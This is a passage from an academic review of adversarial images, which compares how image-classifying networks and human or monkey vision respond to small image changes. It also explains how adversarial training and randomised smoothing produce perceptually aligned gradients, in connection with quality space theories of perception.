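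Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. With all 48 labels on offer, 88% did. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this measure reveals little about how much people and networks agree. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. A participant with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

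| Images and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
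| 3D objects with an altered surface, two labels | 60% | 50% |

In the two experiments that offered all 48 labels, each of the 335 participants agreed with AlexNet on fewer than half of the images.

Both sides accept that agreement was above chance, but they disagree about why. Zhou and Firestone think the images share visual features with the objects that networks classify them as. Dujmović and colleagues think participants mostly used crude cues such as colour to rule out labels. To test this, they took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. For example, the network classifies a pattern containing a bright orange curve as a volcano, and the competing labels were lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement was 28.5% with competing labels like these and 49.8% with random ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. In another experiment, they made new static-like images to fool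 AlexNet and ResNet-18, and agreement was no better than chance.

Dujmović and colleagues seem to be right that the agreement between people and the network is weak. The competing labels made the test harsh, because the experimenters chose them for their resemblance to the pattern, but the network had all the same alternatives and still gave its own label with over 99% confidence.

These experiments provide little evidence about smoothness either way, since nearly all the images are abstract patterns or contain alterations that anyone can see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the machine's label when the change is invisible, like the one that makes GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon. They attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens, because such a change is often too small to alter any pixel on the display. That may be a fair defence of human object recognition, but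 a quality space depends on what the whole subject, including the eyes, can discriminate.

Guessing a label also differs from seeing the object. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one.

### Small biases in people's choices

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether adversarial changes affect what people report. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of a scene, then designed the changes to fool all ten at once. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupt visual processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

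Participants made more mistakes when the researchers had added a pattern to a photograph of a cat to make networks classify it as a dog. Adding the same pattern upside down caused fewer mistakes, so noise alone didn't explain the effect. In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, participants might have to call an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the pattern's target label more often than chance would predict.

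The effect on errors was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data, since the participant numbers match. They estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down patterns. The changes were also visible, at up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, and people with no time limit were generally not fooled. In a later version without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, but Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may simply have hidden important parts of the pictures.

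The main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side. Both might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment. With changes of only 2 steps, participants chose the copy altered towards the named class on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to design the images did so on 85.3%.

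A 52% preference is statistically reliable but tiny. Suppose that 75% correct in a two-choice test counts as one just noticeable difference. In the standard statistical model of such tests, the size of a difference is proportional to z, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve:

z(0.52) / z(0.75) ≈ 0.050 / 0.674 ≈ 0.07

The adversarial change therefore made the omelette more cat-like by about a thirteenth of a just noticeable difference.

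This bias does not mean that the omelette looked like a cat, because participants had to pick one of the two pictures however odd the question seemed. When they only had to name what a single altered image showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. Rosenthal counts a reliable forced choice as discrimination, so on his view the two copies are not strictly indiscriminable. But a quality space has to contain differences smaller than a just noticeable difference anyway, and the difference between the copies seems to be one of them. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the result.

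### Neurons that respond to changes people miss

Individual neurons react much more strongly to image changes than people do. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They measured the length of each change as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length 1.73, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart.

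An experimenter can't calculate the slope of a monkey's visual system the way an attacker can calculate a network's. Guo and colleagues instead fitted a network to the monkey's recorded responses, attacked that network and showed the resulting images to the monkey. They used the new recordings to improve the fit and repeated the process over six days. For each recording site, they divided the change in response by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images.

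By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the monkey. On average, a change of length 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to images from its least preferred category as to images from its favourite. At length 10, the altered images drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from their favourite categories.

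The sites even responded to changes of length 1, which people hardly notice. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. With changes of length 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that vision seems robust but depends on fragile neurons. They suggest that primate vision may be less robust than it seems, or that some unknown mechanism corrects the errors of single neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. A system can be robust even if its parts are not, so the recordings don't show that the monkey's perception is fragile.

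They also conclude that IT does not code object category sparsely. This assumes that the altered images did not fool the monkey, which nobody tested. If the conclusion is correct, it counts against Lau and colleagues' appeal to sparse coding but does not refute them, because the quality space could depend on earlier visual areas or on features other than object category.

Researchers have since produced similar effects in small groups of sites. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, typically worked with about ten IT sites at a time, in three monkeys. They designed image changes to push the group's activity in a chosen direction while changing it as little as possible in other directions. Activity shifted in the chosen direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, and about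 4 standard deviations cover nearly the whole normal range. The image changes were nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept.

This resembles what Sabour and colleagues did to Caffenet when they gave one photograph nearly the same representation as another. But ten sites are a tiny sample of an area with about ten million neurons. Suppose that activity in the whole area varies along 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two random photographs would then be about √2,000, or 45 units, apart. If the altered image moved 2.7 units in one direction and did not move in the others, it would cover only 6% of that distance. If it also moved about 1.1 units in each of the other directions, as it did on average in the untargeted directions of the recordings, it would cover about three quarters.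 The recordings can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers also did not test whether monkeys or people could detect the changes.

Brain imaging can cover whole visual areas in people, but each measurement pools the activity of many neurons. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, scanned three people and found that similarities between activity patterns in early visual areas largely followed what people see. In AlexNet's hidden layers, by contrast, the similarities did not match the network's labels. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans*, scanned 14 people. Adversarial changes and random noise produced slightly different activity patterns, but neither made people worse at sorting the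 images into animate and inanimate things.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) describes tests of targeted image changes on network models of the human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A pilot experiment suggested that most of the changes were too small for people to notice. Their effect on the brain areas themselves is still unknown.

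### Changes that alter what people see

Robust networks are much better than ordinary ones at finding image changes that affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used both kinds to alter photographs of animals. They showed 119 people the images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

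Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people, even at length 30. With a robust ResNet-50, changes of the same length led people to report a different category about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had been guessing. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

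The table compares these changes with smaller ones. For experiments that limited how much each pixel value could change, it gives the greatest length the whole change could have in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Subject | Length of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Szegedy and colleagues) | about 2.5 on average | Wrong label for every image tested |
| People (Guo and colleagues) | 1 | 51% correct at detecting the change |
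| People (Veerabadran and colleagues) | up to 3 | 52% choose the copy altered towards the named class |
| Monkey IT sites (Guo and colleagues) | about 4 on average | Response to the least preferred category matches the favourite |
| People (Gaziv and colleagues) | 30 | About 90% of answers no longer name the original category |
| People (Elsayed and colleagues) | up to 49 | Somewhat more errors after a brief view |

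People's answers therefore changed reliably with perturbations about 12 times as large as those that fooled AlexNet. Compared with a robust network, perturbations had to be only about twice as large to disrupt people's answers equally often.

It is debatable whether these are sharp jumps in perception. A length of 30 is nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and Guo and colleagues note that once changes are longer than about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting a different object into the picture. If an altered photograph of a dog contains visible parts of a crab, people who report a crab are partly right. But the changes made with the robust network were unusually efficient. People reported the target category 10% of the time at a length of only 9, compared with 47 when Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo blended in real photographs of that category.

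Human vision may also have weak spots that this method cannot find, because the researchers attacked a network and not the participants' own visual systems. A recent experiment shows how much the choice of target could matter. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust networks confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Each network agreed with people 65–72% of the time on images that targeted other networks, but only 49–51% of the time, no better than chance, on images that targeted it.

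A network therefore seems much closer to people when nobody has designed the images to exploit it. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have similar weaknesses, since nobody can yet search an individual's visual system in the same way. These would not explain the whole difference, however. Seventeen other robust networks that the images did not target agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

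### Uneven spacing in everyday perception

Human perceptual space is uneven even without adversarial images. In categorical perception, people find it easier to tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally spaced stimuli on the same side. The standard example is speech, where "b" and "p" differ mainly in the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting. If an experimenter lengthens this delay in equal steps, English speakers hear "b" sounds that change rather abruptly into "p" sounds. They are best at telling neighbouring sounds apart near the change.

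Suppose four sounds have delays of 10, 20, 30 and 40 milliseconds, and a listener finds one just noticeable difference between the first and second, five between the second and third, and one between the third and fourth. The physical steps are equal, but the middle step is five times as long as the others in the listener's quality space. Researchers dispute how strong the effect is, because listeners can hear some differences within a category and may partly rely on remembering the labels.

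This unevenness is compatible with the kind of smoothness that matters for a quality space. A larger difference between neural patterns at the boundary would correctly reflect that the listener finds those sounds easier to tell apart. In an adversarial pair, by contrast, the network's representations are far apart although people can barely distinguish the images.

Ambiguous drawings are a more extreme case. A Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, seems to switch between two orientations while the lines on the page stay the same. This violates any limit on how far an experience can change for a given change in the stimulus, because the stimulus does not change at all.

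### How much unevenness to allow

If smooth coding meant that a small change in pixels could never make a large difference, people would not have it either. But people's experiences do have qualitative character, so smooth coding in this sense can't be necessary for it. Any version of the condition that people can meet has to allow some small changes to make large differences.

One option is to limit how steep the jumps can be. Such a limit could separate AlexNet from people, because the difference between them is large. But in the experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, robust networks were only about twice as sensitive as people, and quality space theory gives no reason to put the limit in that narrow gap.

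Limiting how common the steep places are looks less promising, because steep directions seem to be common in human vision too for changes of length 30. Changes of that length, made using robust networks, could alter people's answers for most of the photographs, and could also push people towards a chosen category when the starting image was random noise. Steep directions seem to be rare at length 3, but a frequency limit that works only for very small changes is another limit on steepness.

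It seems better to measure change by what the subject can discriminate, and to call a code smooth if its distances roughly match. Categorical perception is then compatible with smoothness, and so are the altered animal images if people can easily tell them from the originals. The remaining reason to doubt that human vision is smooth comes from inferior temporal cortex (IT) in monkeys. If changes that monkeys cannot detect shift activity across the whole of IT as much as a new photograph does, then distances in IT do not match what monkeys can discriminate.

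A defender of the smoothness condition could respond that the quality space lies in another brain area, or that later areas ignore most of the differences between IT states. If the second response is right, only differences that later areas can use would count towards distance. The same standard would have to apply to artificial networks, so a large shift in a hidden layer would show that a network fails the condition only if it also affected what later layers can distinguish.

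## How does adversarial training produce gradients that people can read?

In experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, image changes designed with a robust network altered what people saw, while equally large changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. In both cases, the researchers changed the image by following the network's input gradient, which is the direction of change that raises a given output fastest. This gradient looks like static in an ordinary network, but in a robust network it contains edges, fur and other things that people recognise, even though nothing in robust training refers to human vision.

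### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the loss on the most harmful version of each photograph that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel value in δ exceeds ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, y is the correct label of photograph x, and E is the average over the training photographs. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation δ, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite it. Researchers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximate the solution with projected gradient descent, which repeats Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack several times with smaller steps.

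Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. The budget was 8 brightness steps out of 255, and the attack took ten steps of size 2. For a picture of a horse, one round of training goes like this:

1. Add a random change of at most 8 to every pixel value.
2. Calculate for each value whether raising it would increase the loss.
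3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, then pull back any that are now more than 8 from the original. A value that started at 120 and has reached 127 would go to 129, so it stops at 128.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been ten moves.
5. Keep the altered picture fixed and adjust the weights so that the network becomes more confident that it shows a horse.

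The attack has to start over in each round because the weights have changed. Running it makes a round take about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

The earlier example with a conspicuous measurement and a faint one shows how this affects a gradient. The two classes' averages on the faint measurement are only 0.2 apart. Suppose the measurements vary independently and an attacker may change each by 0.2. The attacker can then always reverse the faint measurement, so the classifier does best to ignore it, because giving it any weight increases the loss on attacked inputs.

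| Training | Score | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | conspicuous + 40 × faint | 99% | 8% |
| Adversarial | conspicuous | 84% | 79% |

The gradient of such a score is its list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the faint measurement, so following it would change the input in a way nobody notices. The adversarially trained classifier's gradient points along the measurement that people can see.

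The example also shows why robustness reduces accuracy. The robust classifier cannot use the faint measurement, which was the more reliable of the two. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued on theoretical grounds that this kind of trade-off can be unavoidable, not just a result of poor training.

### Stability near the training images

Adversarial training enforces local stability by pushing the loss to stay low everywhere within a small box around each training image. This limits how steeply the loss can change near real photographs (a small local Lipschitz constant). Because the limit applies to the loss, it mainly constrains the network's final scores. Hidden representations can still shift if later layers cancel the shift.

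The formula does not require a graded code, or one that agrees with a human perceiver. A network with a categorical code could give every horse one representation and every dog another, and switch between them somewhere in the gap between the two kinds of picture. It would be perfectly stable around its training images but useless for judging how similar two horses look.

The stability also falls quickly for changes outside the training budget. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against changes with a straight-line length of up to 0.5. It classified 60.8% of the test images correctly under attacks of that length and 18.8% when the attacks could be twice as long. Accuracy was similar, at 19.6%, when the attacker could instead change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps.

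### Pictures from gradients

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if its input gradients resemble features that people recognise as belonging to the target class. The usual test is to pick an image x and a target class t, then repeat many small steps of

x ← x + α ∇ₓ score(x, t)

where α is the step size and ∇ₓ score is the input gradient of the target's score. With an ordinary network, the result is a grainy version of the original picture. With a robust network, the picture starts to look like the target. Researchers also use the term for a single gradient that highlights the relevant parts of an image, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

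Tsipras and colleagues first reported that, in adversarially trained networks, a single gradient of the loss lines up with edges and other features that matter to human viewers. Researchers had previously needed elaborate techniques to get anything readable from a network's gradients. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the gradients are readable because robust training teaches a network to ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do. Such a network can't rely on patterns that those changes would destroy.

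In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used the gradients to generate images. They drew a random starting image from a simple statistical model of the target class, then followed the gradient to raise that class's score. The resulting images looked like members of the class, even though the classifier had been trained only to label images.

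Both results depend on the scores for particular labels. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Logan Engstrom and others from the same group worked with the representation alone. They took a target image x and searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖R(x′) − R(x)‖

where R is the representation in a late hidden layer. This is representation inversion. It resembles Sabour and colleagues' attack, but without a tight limit on how far the pixels may move. With an ordinary network, the search finds images that match the target's representation and look nothing like it. With a robust network, the search produces a recognisable copy of the target, even when the target is a kind of image that was absent from the training set.

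This is probably the most important of the early findings for quality spaces. Adversarial training teaches a network to give nearly identical images similar outputs. Inversion tests the converse, whether images with similar representations also look similar, which the training does not require. The group suggested that in robust networks, images may need similar meanings to have similar representations. They could also invert points on the straight line between two images' representations, which gives a rough picture of what lies between them.

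But an inversion shows only the image that one search found. Other images could have the same representation and look quite different. Jacobsen found that robust networks miss some changes to what an image shows, which suggests that such images exist.

Salvatore and colleagues ran their search on robust networks, starting from pure noise. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, most of the images they found still looked like noise. The images for a single class varied along about 250 dimensions, far fewer than for an ordinary network but far more than for real photographs. One network that withstood 71% of attacks produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but the other classes were unclear, and a network that withstood 43% produced nothing recognisable. This makes sense if adversarial training shapes the network only near photographs. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, started from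 images that already had the rough colours and layout of the class.

### The same effect without adversarial training

Aligned gradients could have been a quirk of training on attacked images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked this with randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

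f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Averaging over this noise flattens steep places. The unit that computes tanh(1000x) has a maximum slope of 1,000, but averaging over noise with σ = 0.5 reduces that to about 1.6. Unlike adversarial training, averaging limits steepness for every possible input, including images of static.

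It also comes with a guarantee. If the smoothed network gives its top class an average probability of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change shorter than

(σ/2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

can alter the label, where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. That is small, given that changes had to be about 30 long to alter people's answers reliably. In practice, researchers have to estimate the averages by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

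Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. They then changed images by a length of up to 40 to raise the score for a target class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The images took on clear features of the target, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, while an ordinary network gave only noise. With more smoothing (σ = 1), the procedure tended to produce a single object, whereas with less (σ = 0.25) it scattered parts of the object over the image. Even good results often lacked overall coherence, such as an image of a solar dish that contained several overlapping dishes.

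So the effect doesn't depend on training with attacks. The evidence is again a set of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, but the pictures clearly differ from those of ordinary networks.

### Training for readable gradients

Ganz and colleagues asked whether the link also runs the other way. They trained networks on unaltered images only, and added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (1 − cos(input gradient for class t, target gradient for class t))

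The sum runs over the classes. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, and λ sets how much alignment counts. Nobody knows what the right gradients are, so the researchers tried four substitutes. Three point from the current image towards a representative of the class: an arbitrary example, the average of all its training images, or the example nearest to the current image. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. They took the direction in which the model would change a noisy image when given the class label, and subtracted the direction in which it would change the image without the label. The difference is the direction that makes the image more typical of that class in particular.

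These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks up to length 0.5 | Attacks up to 8 steps per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one example | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards the nearest example | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
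| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, 8 steps per pixel value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the diffusion gradients gave 55.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 29.3% under attacks up to length 0.5, close to the 58.1% and 30.5% from adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion gradients did better, giving 74.8% and 66.0%, while adversarial training gave 55.0% and 46.0%. Raising λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust.

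The crude targets work surprisingly well. An arrow from a picture of a frog to one arbitrary picture of a truck is a poor model of human perception, but using such arrows as targets raises accuracy under attack from zero to nearly half. The two-measurement example suggests why. Going from the average of one class to the average of the other changes the conspicuous measurement by 2 and the faint one by 0.2. A gradient pointing that way gives the faint measurement a tenth of the weight of the conspicuous one, whereas the ordinary classifier gave it 40 times the weight. The resulting classifier is right 84% of the time without an attack and 79% with one, the same as after adversarial training.

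These results support the claim that a network becomes more robust when its gradients point towards differences big enough to see. They are not enough to show that human-like perception causes robustness. The diffusion model adds something beyond that, but it also brings in a lot of extra knowledge about images.

### Gradients that stay among natural images

Srinivas and colleagues propose a reason why robustness and readable gradients go together. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and researchers often picture them as a thin, curved sheet, or manifold. Some small changes to a photograph move it along the sheet to another plausible photograph, but most move it off the sheet, toward static.

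An input gradient has a part along the sheet and a part at right angles to it. If these have lengths 3 and 1, the part off the sheet makes up 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the gradient's squared length. It also accounts for 10% of the network's average squared response to very small random noise. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two fractions are always equal. So if a network hardly responds to changes that leave the sheet, its gradient lies almost entirely along the sheet, and changing an image in the gradient's direction produces another plausible image.

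It is less obvious why robust training should produce such a network, since the usual methods penalise sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the sheet to tell photographs of different things apart, but needs none off the sheet, so losing sensitivity there does the least harm to its accuracy. They add that an ideal classifier would also ignore changes along the sheet that don't affect the class, such as a different background. In a test with handwritten digits and an irrelevant letter "A" beside them, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than in an ordinary network.

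To test the main idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the sheet. To measure alignment, they compared each network's input gradient with the direction that a diffusion model estimated would make the image more probable. They made the comparison with LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity based on AlexNet's activations.

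As the robust training became stronger, the networks went through three stages. At first they were accurate but responded strongly to changes off the sheet, and their gradients were unreadable. Then this sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the sheet stayed about the same, and alignment rose to a peak. With still stronger training, the networks became too robust. They stopped responding to changes along the sheet as well, their accuracy dropped steeply, and their gradients became less aligned. Networks trained on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline.

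Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to the middle stage, and that the diffusion model is a stand-in for an ideal classifier. They also measured readability with two other networks rather than with people. One of those networks is AlexNet, which Szegedy and colleagues fooled on every image they tried. Still, the explanation fits the pictures well, and later work relies on it. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find paths from one image to another that avoid the faint changes an ordinary network would favour.

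A simpler measure works across a wider range of models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compare where the edges lie in an image with where they lie in its input gradient. They tested 38 models, including vision-language models. In about 84% of pairs, the model with the better match also resisted attacks better, against 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions within the gradient made the ranking much worse, so the spatial pattern matters and not just the size of the values. Matching edges is a weaker property than the one Santurkar and colleagues found, since a gradient can trace the outline of a dog without containing anything that would make the dog look more like a cat.

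### How robust the best networks are

The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A network gets credit for an image only if it labels it correctly under all four. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10 in 2024, using a large network and 300 million synthetic training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 75.3% without retraining the network from scratch. It added an operation that removes small variations of each feature around its average, which weakens attacks more than it reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

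Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The newest robust model on it dated from 2024, and Amini and colleagues still held the top scores:

| Test set | Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Best accuracy under attack | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
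| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs and often more data. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks of exactly the same design, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

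Robustness improves slowly with network size. Among the robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues used, accuracy under attack ranged from 42.2% for one with 44.5 million weights to 62.3% for one with 196.5 million, though the training recipes also differed. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

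That human performance is also about 90%. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test would be 90.5%.

This is partly because the network's gradients are readable. An attack on a robust network follows those gradients, so it tends to add visible features of the wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their labeled class. In 39% of these, most human viewers made the same mistake as the network. With all 727 removed, the network scored 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%.

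The 90% figure comes from only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed for human vision. The limit probably also reflects the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, a budget of 4 brightness steps allows a change of length 6.1 at most, and even changes of length 9 seldom led Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's participants to report the target category. People would therefore probably lose little accuracy within the ImageNet budget, whereas the best robust network's accuracy falls from 78.8% to 62.1%.

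## Do robust networks come closer to human similarity spaces?

Readable gradients show that a robust network responds to features people can see, but they reveal little about its similarity space. A gradient gives one direction of change for one class at one image, whereas a similarity space consists of the distances among all the stimuli a subject can perceive. Two networks can have the same gradients and quite different distances.

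Suppose a layer has two units. The first responds to how dog-like a picture is and the second to its overall colour, and the score for "dog" depends only on the first. Picture A produces the values (1, 0.1), B produces (1, 0.2) and C produces (3, 0.1). B is 0.1 from A and C is 2 from A, so B is nearer. If the second unit's output is multiplied by 100, B is 10 from A and C is still 2 from A, so C is now nearer, but the gradient of the "dog" score does not change.

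Researchers therefore have to compare the distances themselves. Local tests use small changes to a single image, while global tests compare pictures of different things. Robust networks do better than ordinary ones on most local tests. There is much less evidence from global tests, and it shows a large remaining gap between robust networks and humans.

### Predicting which distortions people can see

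A network's Jacobian, J, is the table of slopes that describes how fast each unit in a layer changes with each pixel value. If an experimenter adds a faint distortion of strength α in the direction e, the layer's representation moves by about α‖Je‖. Now suppose that a perceiver has to read this representation through a fixed amount of random noise. The distortion becomes detectable when the shift stands out from the noise, so the predicted threshold is proportional to

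1 / ‖Je‖

The classifier that scored its inputs as conspicuous + 40 × faint has the Jacobian (1, 40). If it were a model of human vision, people would notice changes in the faint measurement 40 times smaller than those they notice in the conspicuous one. The adversarially trained classifier has the Jacobian (1, 0), so under the same assumption people would never notice a change in the faint measurement.

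Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested such predictions on people. For each of six photographs, they calculated the directions in which a layer responds most and least strongly, which are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues were 400 and 1, the predicted threshold for seeing the second distortion would be √400, or 20, times that for the first. Participants viewed the photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength at which they were right 75% of the time. This is a just noticeable difference of the kind that Rosenthal's method requires, measured in directions calculated from the network.

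A layer is a good model of human sensitivity if people's detection thresholds are far apart for the distortions it predicts to be most and least visible. By this measure, the early layers of VGG16, an ordinary image classifier, did moderately well and the later layers did worse. People fairly easily saw even the distortions that the later layers predicted to be least visible, so those layers must be insensitive to changes that people notice.

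In a second experiment, Berardino and colleagues trained several models to predict people's ratings of image distortion. A general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86 with ratings not used in training. A model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, reached 0.82 with only 12 parameters. But when 19 people tried to detect distortions derived from each model, the small model predicted their detection thresholds much better than the large network did. The large network also did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16, which had never been fitted to any ratings. A network can therefore predict people's ratings of a standard set of distortions well and still mispredict which small changes they can see.

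None of these networks was robust. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, show that adversarial training greatly changes which distortions a network responds to. They searched for the pair of small distortions that best separates a group of networks by their relative sensitivity to the two. In a group of ordinary and robust versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the best pair separated the robust networks from the ordinary ones, regardless of architecture. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to a distortion that looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the robust networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour or to shading around edges. Training on images with altered textures, another way to make networks more like people, had no such effect.

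The researchers did not measure human thresholds for these distortions, so their results do not establish that the robust networks are closer to human vision. Measuring them would take fairly little work, since the experiment needs only two thresholds per photograph however many networks are in the group.

### Measuring how different two images look

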